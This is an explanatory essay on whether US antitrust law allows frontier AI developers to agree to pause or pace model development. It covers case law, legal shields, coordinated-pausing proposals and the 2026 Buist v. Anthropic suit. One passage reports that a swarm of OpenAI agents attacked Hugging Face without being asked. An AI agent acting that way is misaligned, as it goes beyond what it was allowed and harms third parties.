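# Statutory exemptions and government-supervised coordination for AI safety agreements

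## What antitrust law forbids and what a legal shield must do

Antitrust law is United States law that protects competition between businesses. Its central rule, which dates from 1890, forbids competitors to agree to compete less. Anthropic, a leading developer of artificial intelligence (AI), has said that it would expect to slow down or pause its work if its rivals verifiably did the same. Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent this.

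A pacing agreement is an agreement among AI developers to delay or limit the training, development or release of models. Suppose three rival developers agree to run the same test for dangerous capabilities on every new model, and to withhold for 90 days any model that fails (the "90-day case"). Even if caution is their only motive, a customer, a state or the federal government could take them to court. How much protection they need depends on what the law forbids and who can enforce it.

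### Agreements and restraints

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, outlaws every contract, conspiracy or similar arrangement that restrains trade between states, and makes it a felony to enter into one. A violation therefore requires an agreement and a restraint.

An agreement does not have to be signed to violate antitrust law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), a primer for investigators, describes an agreement as a meeting of the minds between two or more independent businesses or individuals. Prosecutors can prove one through a participant's testimony, emails and calendar entries, or a pattern of conduct that points to an understanding. For the offenses the Department usually prosecutes, such as price fixing, the agreement is itself the crime, whether or not the parties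 carried it out or anyone lost money. If a court placed the 90-day case among these offenses, the developers would have broken the law on the day they made their commitments, even if every model then passed the test.

Section 1 does not apply to decisions a firm makes alone. A developer can withhold its own model for 90 days, or permanently, because its own staff found a danger. An invitation that a rival turns down is not an agreement either, although the Department can charge some failed invitations to collude under other laws, for instance as attempted monopolization. Developers who want to rely on each other's restraint have a harder time because, as Felstead observes, the features that would make a joint pause work (firm commitments, notices to rivals, verification, consequences for defectors) are also the evidence that an agreement exists.

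The word "every" in Section 1 cannot be taken literally, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements so plainly anticompetitive that a judge doesn't need to study the industry. Price fixing is the usual example. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, looking at the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it to decide whether it promotes or suppresses competition. The Court illustrated this with an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The public lost a competitor for a while, but in the long run such promises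 make businesses easier to sell and so give people a reason to build them.

An agreement to limit output is dangerous because it can do the same harm as price fixing. When rivals jointly sell less, buyers pay more or go without. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, which listed output limitation with price fixing among the practices that courts ordinarily condemn per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high." The Court still applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, so output limits are not always condemned per se. But the 90-day case is, in form, a promise by three competitors not to sell certain products for a certain time, and their lawyers could not rule out per se treatment.

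The U.S. Department of Justice also generally reserves criminal charges under Section 1 for per se violations, according to *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. A company can be fined up to $100 million, or up to twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more.

### The plea of public safety

*Professional Engineers* is the main reason to doubt that a court would go easier on competitors who restrain themselves for the sake of the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap and inferior work and so endanger public health and safety.

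The trial court never decided whether this was true, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks how an agreement affects competition. Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act, and the Court called the Society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of that law. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if they are badly made, and exempting all such products would amount to repealing the statute. The Court said that an industry's argument that competition does not suit it is "properly addressed to Congress."

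Even if AI developers brought excellent evidence that a model is dangerous, a court that followed *Professional Engineers* closely might treat the evidence as irrelevant.

The decision leaves some openings. In a footnote, the Court accepted that sellers may impose marketing restraints to protect the public from harm, provided that the restraints have no anticompetitive effect and are reasonably ancillary to that purpose. It also allowed that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition in a profession. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist thought the Court did not need to decide whether the rule of reason, as applied to professions, could ever take account of benefits other than more competition. Felstead suggests that a court might judge a monitored pause more leniently because the worst harms from AI would be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction.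 This is possible, but the collapse of a bridge or airport also kills people who bought nothing, and the Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument. A developer could reasonably make these arguments in court, but it would be rash to sign a pacing agreement relying on them.

### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce the federal antitrust laws. The Justice Department brings civil suits, and only it can obtain criminal penalties. When a violation injures the federal government, for example as a customer, the government can recover three times its loss under the U.S. Code's *Suits by United States; amount of recovery; prejudgment interest* (2024).

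The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a separate federal agency, mainly enforces its own statute, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition." These include anything that would violate the Sherman Act (FTC, 2025). The FTC can order a company to stop a violation, ask a court for an injunction, and seek civil penalties from a company that disobeys a final order.

State attorneys general are the third group of enforcers. According to the FTC's guide to the enforcers, they can bring federal antitrust suits on behalf of their residents or of the state as a purchaser, and can also enforce their own state's antitrust laws. Dale Collins's lecture slides for a Georgetown University course (2022) list injunctions and damages for residents among the aims of such suits.

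The last group, businesses and individuals, files most of the cases. They can seek injunctions and sue under state law, but damages are the greater threat. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation recovers "threefold the damages," known as treble damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. In the 90-day case, a software company might have built a product around a model that the developers then withheld. If it proved that the agreement was unlawful and had cost it $10 million, it would collect $30 million and its legal costs. Proving the loss might be hard, because the company would have to show what it would have earned with a model that nobody had yet sold. But a widely used model has many customers, and they can sue as a class.

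Suppose the Justice Department tells the three developers that it welcomes their agreement and will not sue. That promise covers only the Department's own actions. Customers could still sue under a right that Congress gave them and the Department cannot waive. Federal enforcement discretion does not bind state attorneys general either, as Felstead points out. The Department's promise also may not last, because prosecutors have five years to bring antitrust charges, which is longer than a presidential term, and new leadership may view the agreement differently. If the Department won a conviction, private plaintiffs could use it as prima facie evidence (proof that suffices unless the defendant rebuts it) in their own suits for treble damages.

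### The forms of protection, ranked

The value of a legal shield therefore depends on which plaintiffs it stops and how early. Even a defendant who wins an antitrust case can spend years on it. The government sued the engineers in 1972, the parties compiled a large record, and the Supreme Court ruled six years later.

The strongest protection is a full exemption, a statutory provision that antitrust law does not apply to specified conduct. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides that the exchange of certain information for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). An exemption binds everyone who sues under the laws it covers, whether a federal agency, a state or a customer. A careful drafter would cover state as well as federal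 antitrust laws, since a plaintiff who cannot use the federal statute may turn to a state one. An exemption cannot stop anyone from filing a suit, but it can end one before trial, because the judge only has to decide whether the conduct fits the statute's description.

Immunity ranks second. It comes from judges, who recognize it when a state or a federal regulator has taken charge of the conduct. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, a post on a technology industry association's blog, gives the example of a California law, reviewed by the Supreme Court in the 1940s, that controlled raisin production. Immunity blocks federal antitrust claims no matter who brings them, and a judge can dismiss a case on that ground before trial. It is less dependable than an exemption because the firms must show that officials actually took charge, and a plaintiff can dispute the facts. Its boundaries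 also shift as courts decide new cases, so a firm may learn only during a lawsuit whether it had immunity.

An affirmative defense is weaker still, because the accused firm can use it only after being sued, and must raise it and prove that it met every condition. This usually means handing over documents and producing witnesses, and the case ends early only if nobody seriously disputes the facts. The Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial mobilization, provides this kind of defense for certain agreements that the government sponsors and approves. If the defense succeeds, it defeats any claim the statute covers, including claims by customers.

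A weaker shield is a statute that guarantees the rule of reason, which removes the danger of per se condemnation, and reduces damages. Congress passed one for joint research ventures, whose members can face actual rather than treble damages. Such a statute binds the courts in both private and public suits, but it does not end a suit early. If anything, it commits the parties to the longer rule-of-reason trial, and after *Professional Engineers* the court might not count safety in a firm's favor. The research statute would not help in the 90-day case anyway because, as Felstead notes, it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

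Agency guidance is the weakest form of legal protection. It does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs, and often does not bind even the agency that wrote it. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice states in its primer for investigators that the document creates no rights and does not limit the Department's discretion. Agencies can also withdraw guidance, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in December 2024 with their guidelines on collaborations among competitors. Those guidelines had included a safe harbor, meaning a set of conditions that protect conduct from some or all liability, in the form of "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to do harm. A company can still ask the Department to review a specific plan in advance. A favorable answer makes a federal case less likely, but it gives a judge no ground for dismissing a suit by anyone else.

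### Why the wording of an exemption matters

Even the strongest exemption protects only what its text covers, and courts read that text narrowly. They reason that Congress committed the country to open competition, so anyone who claims an exemption must fit squarely within its terms. The U.S. Supreme Court stated in *Union Labor Life Insurance Co. v. Pireno* (1982) that "exemptions from the antitrust laws must be construed narrowly," a rule it had already relied on in *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979). The rule applies both to exemptions that Congress wrote and to those that courts infer.

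In *Pireno*, the Court held that a statutory exemption for the "business of insurance" did not cover an insurer's use of a committee to review claims, though checking claims before paying them may sound like part of that business to a layman. The Maryland insurer, which sold health policies in New York, had asked a committee of ten practicing New York chiropractors to advise it on whether other chiropractors' treatments were necessary and their fees reasonable. One of the chiropractors under review sued, claiming that the committee was used to fix prices. The Court considered whether the practice spread the policyholder's risk, whether it was an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it was limited to companies within the insurance industry. The committee failed the first two tests, and the involvement of outsiders counted against it on the third.

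The insurer could hardly have predicted this. It had won in the trial court after extensive discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), but lost on appeal. Another federal appeals court had ruled the opposite way on nearly identical facts, and three of the nine justices dissented.

A judge would presumably read an exemption for AI safety the same way. If Congress protected agreements to test models but did not mention withholding them, the shared test in the 90-day case might be exempt while the delay was not. If the text covered agreements "among developers," a plaintiff could argue that it left out the independent laboratory that ran the test. An agreement outside the exemption would be subject to Section 1, where the firms must argue about the per se rule and the rule of reason, but it would not be illegal merely for falling outside, as the Court said in *Pireno*.

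## Deciding whether a safety agreement needs an exemption

An exemption protects only the conduct it describes, so developers and legislators first have to work out which conduct needs protection. Much safety work doesn't need an exemption. The most important factor is how much each company still decides for itself under the agreement. A company that learns about a new kind of cyberattack from a rival is as free as before to release its next model, but it gives up that freedom if it promises the rival to hold the model back.

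### From sharing to pacing

Developers run the least antitrust risk when they exchange technical information about threats. One developer might warn the others about a trick that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, and each would then decide how to fix its own product. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal briefing for businesses, cooperation on AI safety can resemble such sharing when it concerns model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports or defensive techniques.

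Even sharing information about a flaw can harm competition if a developer also describes its unreleased model and planned launch date, because its rivals then know how hard they need to compete. An arrangement can also harm companies it leaves out. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, gives the example of Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic's Mythos model scans critical infrastructure for security holes. Members get exclusive access to a preview of the model, and an April 2026 analysis in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that this could violate Section 1.

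Joint testing involves closer contact between rivals, who might agree on a method, pay one laboratory to apply it, or examine each other's models before release. The agreement does not limit what anyone sells as long as each company decides alone what to do about the results. But a good test of an unreleased model reveals what it can do and roughly when it will be ready, and Mondaq lists capabilities and release timing among the more competitively sensitive subjects. A laboratory would reveal much less if it told the other developers only whether a model had passed.

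A common safety threshold is a shared view of how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. Developers who publish such a view but still make their own release decisions add little risk beyond that of joint testing. But according to aicentral, a company that helps set the threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model clears it. A startup might complain that three large rivals had chosen a standard only they could afford to meet.

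The exposure grows sharply when developers attach a consequence to reaching the threshold. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, gives the example of a checkpoint for models that can exploit software vulnerabilities on their own at a certain success rate. The developer of such a model would have to obtain specified certifications that the model is aligned (roughly, that it behaves as its makers intend) before developing or deploying it further.

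Rivals that promise each other to observe that checkpoint have made a pacing agreement, the kind with the greatest legal exposure. They could also set the pace by capping the computing power each uses for training, restricting how training runs are structured, or limiting the use of AI systems to build better ones. Holland & Knight expects the form of the promise to matter significantly. A court would view a commitment to slow down together very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that keep their own timelines.

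The 90-day case combines several of these arrangements. The three developers share a test and a pass mark, and they promise to withhold any model that fails. Without the promise, they would probably not need an exemption, provided they were careful about what the test results disclosed. But they would also lose the assurance that a rival's failed model will stay off the market, which was the reason for making an agreement.

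### Coordinated pausing

According to Felstead, the most developed proposal for a joint pause comes from AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test their frontier (most advanced) models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are notified and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds the developers set in advance.

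Coordinated pausing goes further than the 90-day case, where a failed test delays only the model that failed. If one company's model fails a test, a rival might have to stop developing a similar model that has never failed one.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a pause, and Felstead's June 2026 analysis shows that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to it. In the purely voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement, but Felstead doubts that it would achieve much. Anthropic has argued that a pause by a single company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to deliberate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training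 runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident that the others would follow.

A formal agreement to pause removes that doubt and significantly raises the legal risk. Because the developers commit to curtail supply, a court might see the agreement as a "naked" restriction on output, meaning one that does not support a larger joint venture, and condemn it per se.

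Alaga and Schuett also describe an intermediate version with a mutual auditor. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, so no developer promises anything directly to a rival. Felstead finds this version more defensible but points out that one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output.

Courts have inferred an agreement from separate dealings like these before. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked each to impose certain restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had agreed with each other, because each knew that the plan called for joint action and took part anyway. Developers who signed matching contracts with one auditor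 would know at least as much about each other's intentions as the distributors did. Using an auditor might help persuade a judge that the pause was really about safety, but the developers would still have an agreement with each other.

With or without an auditor, the features that make a joint pause work also help prove that an agreement exists, as Felstead warned. A notice that a model has failed is a message between competitors about future supply. A penalty for leaving early shows that everyone had promised to stay, and an inspector's records show who stopped work and for how long. Lawyers can therefore reduce this evidence mainly by removing the things that let developers trust each other. Felstead adds that the problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring.

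### What the 90-day case could cost

Some illustrative figures show how private damages could build up. Suppose the three developers have 10 million subscribers between them, each paying $20 a month, and that the agreement keeps their new models off the market for three months. The subscribers pay $600 million over that time. Suppose also that they persuade a jury that competition would otherwise have given them better models for the same price, and that the service they received was worth 5% less as a result. The damages would be:

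10,000,000 subscribers × $20 × 3 months × 5% = $30 million

After trebling, the developers would owe $90 million, plus the plaintiffs' legal fees.

The 5% figure is the least certain of these assumptions. At 1% the trebled award would be $18 million, and at 20% it would be $360 million. To support a high figure, the subscribers could point to rapid progress in AI. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, a three-month delay could mean a noticeably weaker product. The developers would reply that a responsible company would have held back a model that failed a danger test even without the agreement. If the jury believed that each of them would have done so for just as long, it would find that the agreement caused no loss.

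Each subscriber in this example loses $3 and could recover $9 after trebling. That is too little to justify hiring a lawyer, but a class action lets a few subscribers sue on behalf of all 10 million.

Participants in an antitrust conspiracy are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiffs could collect the whole award from any one of the developers, regardless of its share of the business. A developer with a tenth of the subscribers could owe $90 million instead of $9 million. It could not make the others reimburse it, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right to contribution.

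This pressures defendants to settle, even those with a good case. Courts subtract settlements from the trebled total. If two of the developers settled early for $10 million each and the third lost at trial, it would owe the remaining $70 million.

An award of $90 million is 15% of what the subscribers paid during the three months, and a large developer could probably absorb it. But the calculation covers only consumer subscriptions and only one pause. Businesses that build products on the models may have larger and better documented losses. The calculation also leaves out any criminal fine. Executives who could face prison under the per se rule would have a reason to refuse the agreement even if the expected damages were small.

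### The dispute over a waiver

These questions became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could make progress too fast to control. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but to take enough time to make each one safe. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

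His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and on its own, so this step needed no agreement with competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

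The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination would be "legally challenging" and would require government support. Holland & Knight quotes a footnote in which he named "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions." According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in the companies' discussions.

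This wording left it unclear whether Amodei was asking for something as limited as permission to discuss a security flaw or as broad as permission to discuss how long everybody should delay the next model. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood him to be asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* went further, reporting that AI companies were seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Some of the apparent disagreement that followed came from people answering different questions.

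There was little disagreement about sharing and other ordinary safety work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI could start work without waiting for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). NDTV Profit reported that his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Lehane compared this to the airline industry, where competitors also help each other on safety. Both men were talking about work that the companies could start at once or had already started, and neither claimed in these remarks that OpenAI could lawfully promise its rivals to delay a model.

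Officials said much the same about cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, pointed to the existing guidance on cybersecurity and said the administration was considering an update to address threats from AI. He also offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. According to Perfil, he said no developer had asked for a meeting. That is hard to reconcile with Law360's report that companies had approached federal regulators, unless they had gone to a different agency.

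Two former officials quoted by Mondaq also rejected the need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's post, argued that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" does not need one because the antitrust laws do not prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws were sufficient to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products." Her argument differs slightly from Kanter's, since competitors have less reason to police one another if other laws already hold each developer responsible for an unsafe product.

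The officials gave no comparable reassurance about pace, which was the harder subject. Kanter said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, was openly hostile to an exemption, though he said this was his personal opinion. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, the regulations would be barriers to entry that protect established companies, and he said the request sounded like "moat digging." Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver."

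Ferguson's objection is a good reason to be careful about granting an exemption, but it does not show that developers could do without one. If the law already allowed rivals to agree on a slower pace, an exemption would add little to their power. His worry also applies more to the regulations than to the pause. In the 90-day case, a newcomer that had not signed the agreement could keep selling its models while the three large developers waited, so the pause by itself might help it. The newcomer would suffer if the government also imposed the test on everyone and made it very expensive. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this complaint about Amodei's plan, arguing that only large companies could afford heavy regulation.

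David Sacks, the chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, thought the leading companies needed no permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead of everyone else. He added that they had commercial reasons to slow down, since customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the developer to lawsuits.

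This is sound legal advice for a company that acts alone. But Sacks, who had just described the two companies as a duopoly, then said that the easiest way for them not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "is for you to agree not to build it." An agreement between the only two leading suppliers not to make a product is close to the center of what Section 1 forbids, and Sacks has no power to waive that prohibition.

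The proposals in Congress reflect the same split between sharing information and regulating pace. According to NDTV Profit, a bill by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would let AI companies share information about certain serious threats. Amodei increasingly favored regulating pace, which he thought would be more effective than voluntary cooperation because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves. If Congress imposed such limits, the companies would have much less need for an exemption. But Congress might take a long time to act, and President Trump had already called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax."

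### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, while officials were still discussing the matter, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They filed the suit six days after Amodei's first essay. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all other paid subscribers in the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

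The plaintiffs argue, as in the illustrative calculation above, that a subscription is worth less if the models behind it improve more slowly. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to Tom's Hardware, they accept that development needs to slow for safety, but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability." In other words, each company should be careful on its own. They add that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous," which closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

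The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July 2026, when the leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They say most of it took place on September 12, the day Amodei published his essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support within hours, and the plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances.

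The plaintiffs' evidence is all public. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint, only press reports and statements by named executives. The plaintiffs present this as a strength, since the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public."

The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver against the companies. Amodei wrote that certain conversations would need one, and nobody granted it. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the joint work had been going on for weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies must have known they were coordinating because they asked whether it was legal, and that going ahead showed their intent.

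*Interstate Circuit* partly supports the plaintiffs. The film distributors had also received a letter openly inviting them to act together, and the Court did not require proof of a secret meeting. But the distributors then imposed the restrictions the letter had asked for. Amodei's essay and the replies do not obviously contain a promise to withhold a particular model or stay below a set level of computing power. Miller describes the other executives as endorsing "variations" on the proposal, and people can support the same cause without agreeing on what each will do.

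This could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs at an early stage. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by competitors is not enough. The waiver request is weak evidence of an agreement, because a company that had agreed to nothing and wanted to stay within the law would ask for permission first. Lehane's account of several weeks of joint work could refer to exchanges of technical information, which even skeptical officials regard as lawful. The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement had made their service worse, which is difficult within a week.

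By December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of a ruling, so the court may not yet have decided whether these statements could amount to an agreement. Subscribers who sued over the 90-day case would find it much easier to prove an agreement, because they could produce a written commitment with a named test and a fixed period, and a list of the models that the developers had withheld.

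## Making commitments at a government's invitation

Amodei's essay named government mediation as one possible answer to the antitrust problem. A president can gather the heads of the leading developers and ask them for promises without waiting for Congress, but the invitation does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. Congress wrote the Sherman Act, and an official cannot suspend it to let competitors cooperate unless Congress has given him that power. Several oil companies were held liable for propping up the price of gasoline for more than a year, even though federal officials had known about it.

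### The oil-buying programs

Their case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co., Inc.* (1940). In the early 1930s American oil fields produced far more than the market could absorb, and crude oil once fell to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Small independent refiners had little storage, so they sold much of their gasoline as soon as they made it, at whatever price they could get. This "distress" gasoline pushed down the price of other gasoline.

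In 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries write codes of conduct and exempted from the antitrust laws any conduct that complied with an approved code. The Secretary of the Interior, who administered the oil code, told an industry committee that "our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." In 1934 he approved four programs in which large companies bought distress gasoline. The programs apparently did not last long, because the Justice Department questioned their legality.

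In July 1934 the Secretary wrote to Charles Arnott, a vice president of Socony-Vacuum, and authorized him to set up committees to end local price wars. The Secretary added that the committees' activities had to comply with the Act. According to evidence the defendants later offered, Arnott's lawyer advised him that the letter was not precisely an approval of any agreement but was "for all practical purposes a complete protection."

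Arnott's committees soon went further. In February 1935 the large companies worked out a new buying program but never obtained formal approval for it. Each month a committee surveyed how much distress gasoline the independent refiners in the Mid-Continent oil field would have, usually 600 to 800 railroad tank cars. Each large company took responsibility for buying from one or more of these refiners, called its "dancing partners." The companies signed no contract with each other and set no penalty for dropping out. They began buying in March, and ran a related program in East Texas. By the middle of June the average price at service stations in 28 midwestern cities had risen about 10%, from 12.56 to 13.83 cents a gallon before tax.

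Federal officials knew a good deal about the program. Arnott described it to the board that advised the Secretary, and when the board's chairman asked whether it violated the antitrust laws, Arnott said he did not believe so. He later testified that he would have stopped if he had thought the board disapproved. The defendants also offered to prove that the chairman had asked him to do the same for refiners in Pennsylvania. But in April 1935 the Secretary warned Arnott in a letter that agreements which might conflict with antitrust law needed specific approval, and asked for a report on any that existed.

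The Recovery Act expired in June 1935, after the Supreme Court struck down its code-making provisions. The companies went on buying well into 1936. That December a grand jury indicted them, and a trial jury later convicted 16 companies and 30 individuals. The trial judge threw out some of the verdicts, and an appeals court ordered a new trial for the rest. The Supreme Court then restored the convictions of the 12 companies and five men who remained.

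The defendants admitted that they had no formal approval but argued that the officials' attitude showed the program to be reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that price fixing is illegal per se, so reasonableness was not an issue and the trial judge had rightly kept such evidence from the jury. Officials may have "winked at" the programs or tacitly approved them, but a company could obtain immunity only in the way Congress had specified. Otherwise "virtual volunteers" would be deciding national policy in place of Congress and the people it had chosen. Even a formal approval would have lapsed with the Act in June 1935.

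AI developers could try to distinguish the case on the ground that it concerned prices. If a court instead judged a safety pause under the rule of reason, an official request might help show why the companies had agreed. But a good motive does not make an agreement lawful if it harms competition, as the engineers found. The request would make a federal prosecution unlikely, though customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

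The developers would be worse off than Arnott in one respect, because he could have applied for an exemption under the Recovery Act, while their nearest equivalent is the Defense Production Act's procedure for agreements that the government sponsors. A company that instead relied on a friendly letter from an official would be making the same mistake Arnott did.

### Asking for a rule and acting before it exists

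Antitrust law allows competitors to ask the government for a rule jointly. Lawyers call this protection the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court decisions. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies from jointly seeking government action, even if they hope it will hurt their competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it applied the same principle to a coal miners' union and large coal companies that had lobbied the Secretary of Labor.

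The three developers in the 90-day case could therefore hire one lobbyist and jointly ask Congress to require a 90-day delay for any model that fails a dangerous-capability test. If Congress agreed, they would be obeying a law when they withheld a model. The doctrine would not protect them if they started withholding models together while Congress was still considering the request.

About 100 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, and the city gave in. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the lawyers argued that they had been petitioning the government, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. The Court distinguished *Noerr*, where any restraint on the truckers would have come from the government's action, whereas the lawyers had imposed a restraint themselves to obtain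 government action. Developers who jointly stopped releasing models until Congress passed a safety law would be using a similar tactic. They could say that, unlike the lawyers, they were not asking for more money, but they would still be jointly refusing to supply their customers.

Companies that agree on a rule among themselves get little antitrust protection from the fact that a government is likely to adopt it later. Many states and cities adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. When the association considered approving plastic conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires), makers of steel conduit packed its annual meeting with new members, who voted the proposal down by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying. The association was a private body whose members included companies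 with money at stake, and its decision had hurt the plastic manufacturer in the market without any government action. Similarly, AI developers who write a shared safety test may urge an agency to adopt it, but the protection for lobbying doesn't cover an agreement among themselves to keep products that fail it off the market.

### What developers have promised governments

AI developers have made several rounds of commitments at governments' invitation. Most of these concern testing and internal controls rather than delay.

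In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their unreleased models from theft. According to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar promises in a second round. None of the companies promised to delay a model for a set time. The commitments carried no penalty of their own, but the FTC might have pursued a company for deceiving consumers if it publicly claimed to keep them and did not.

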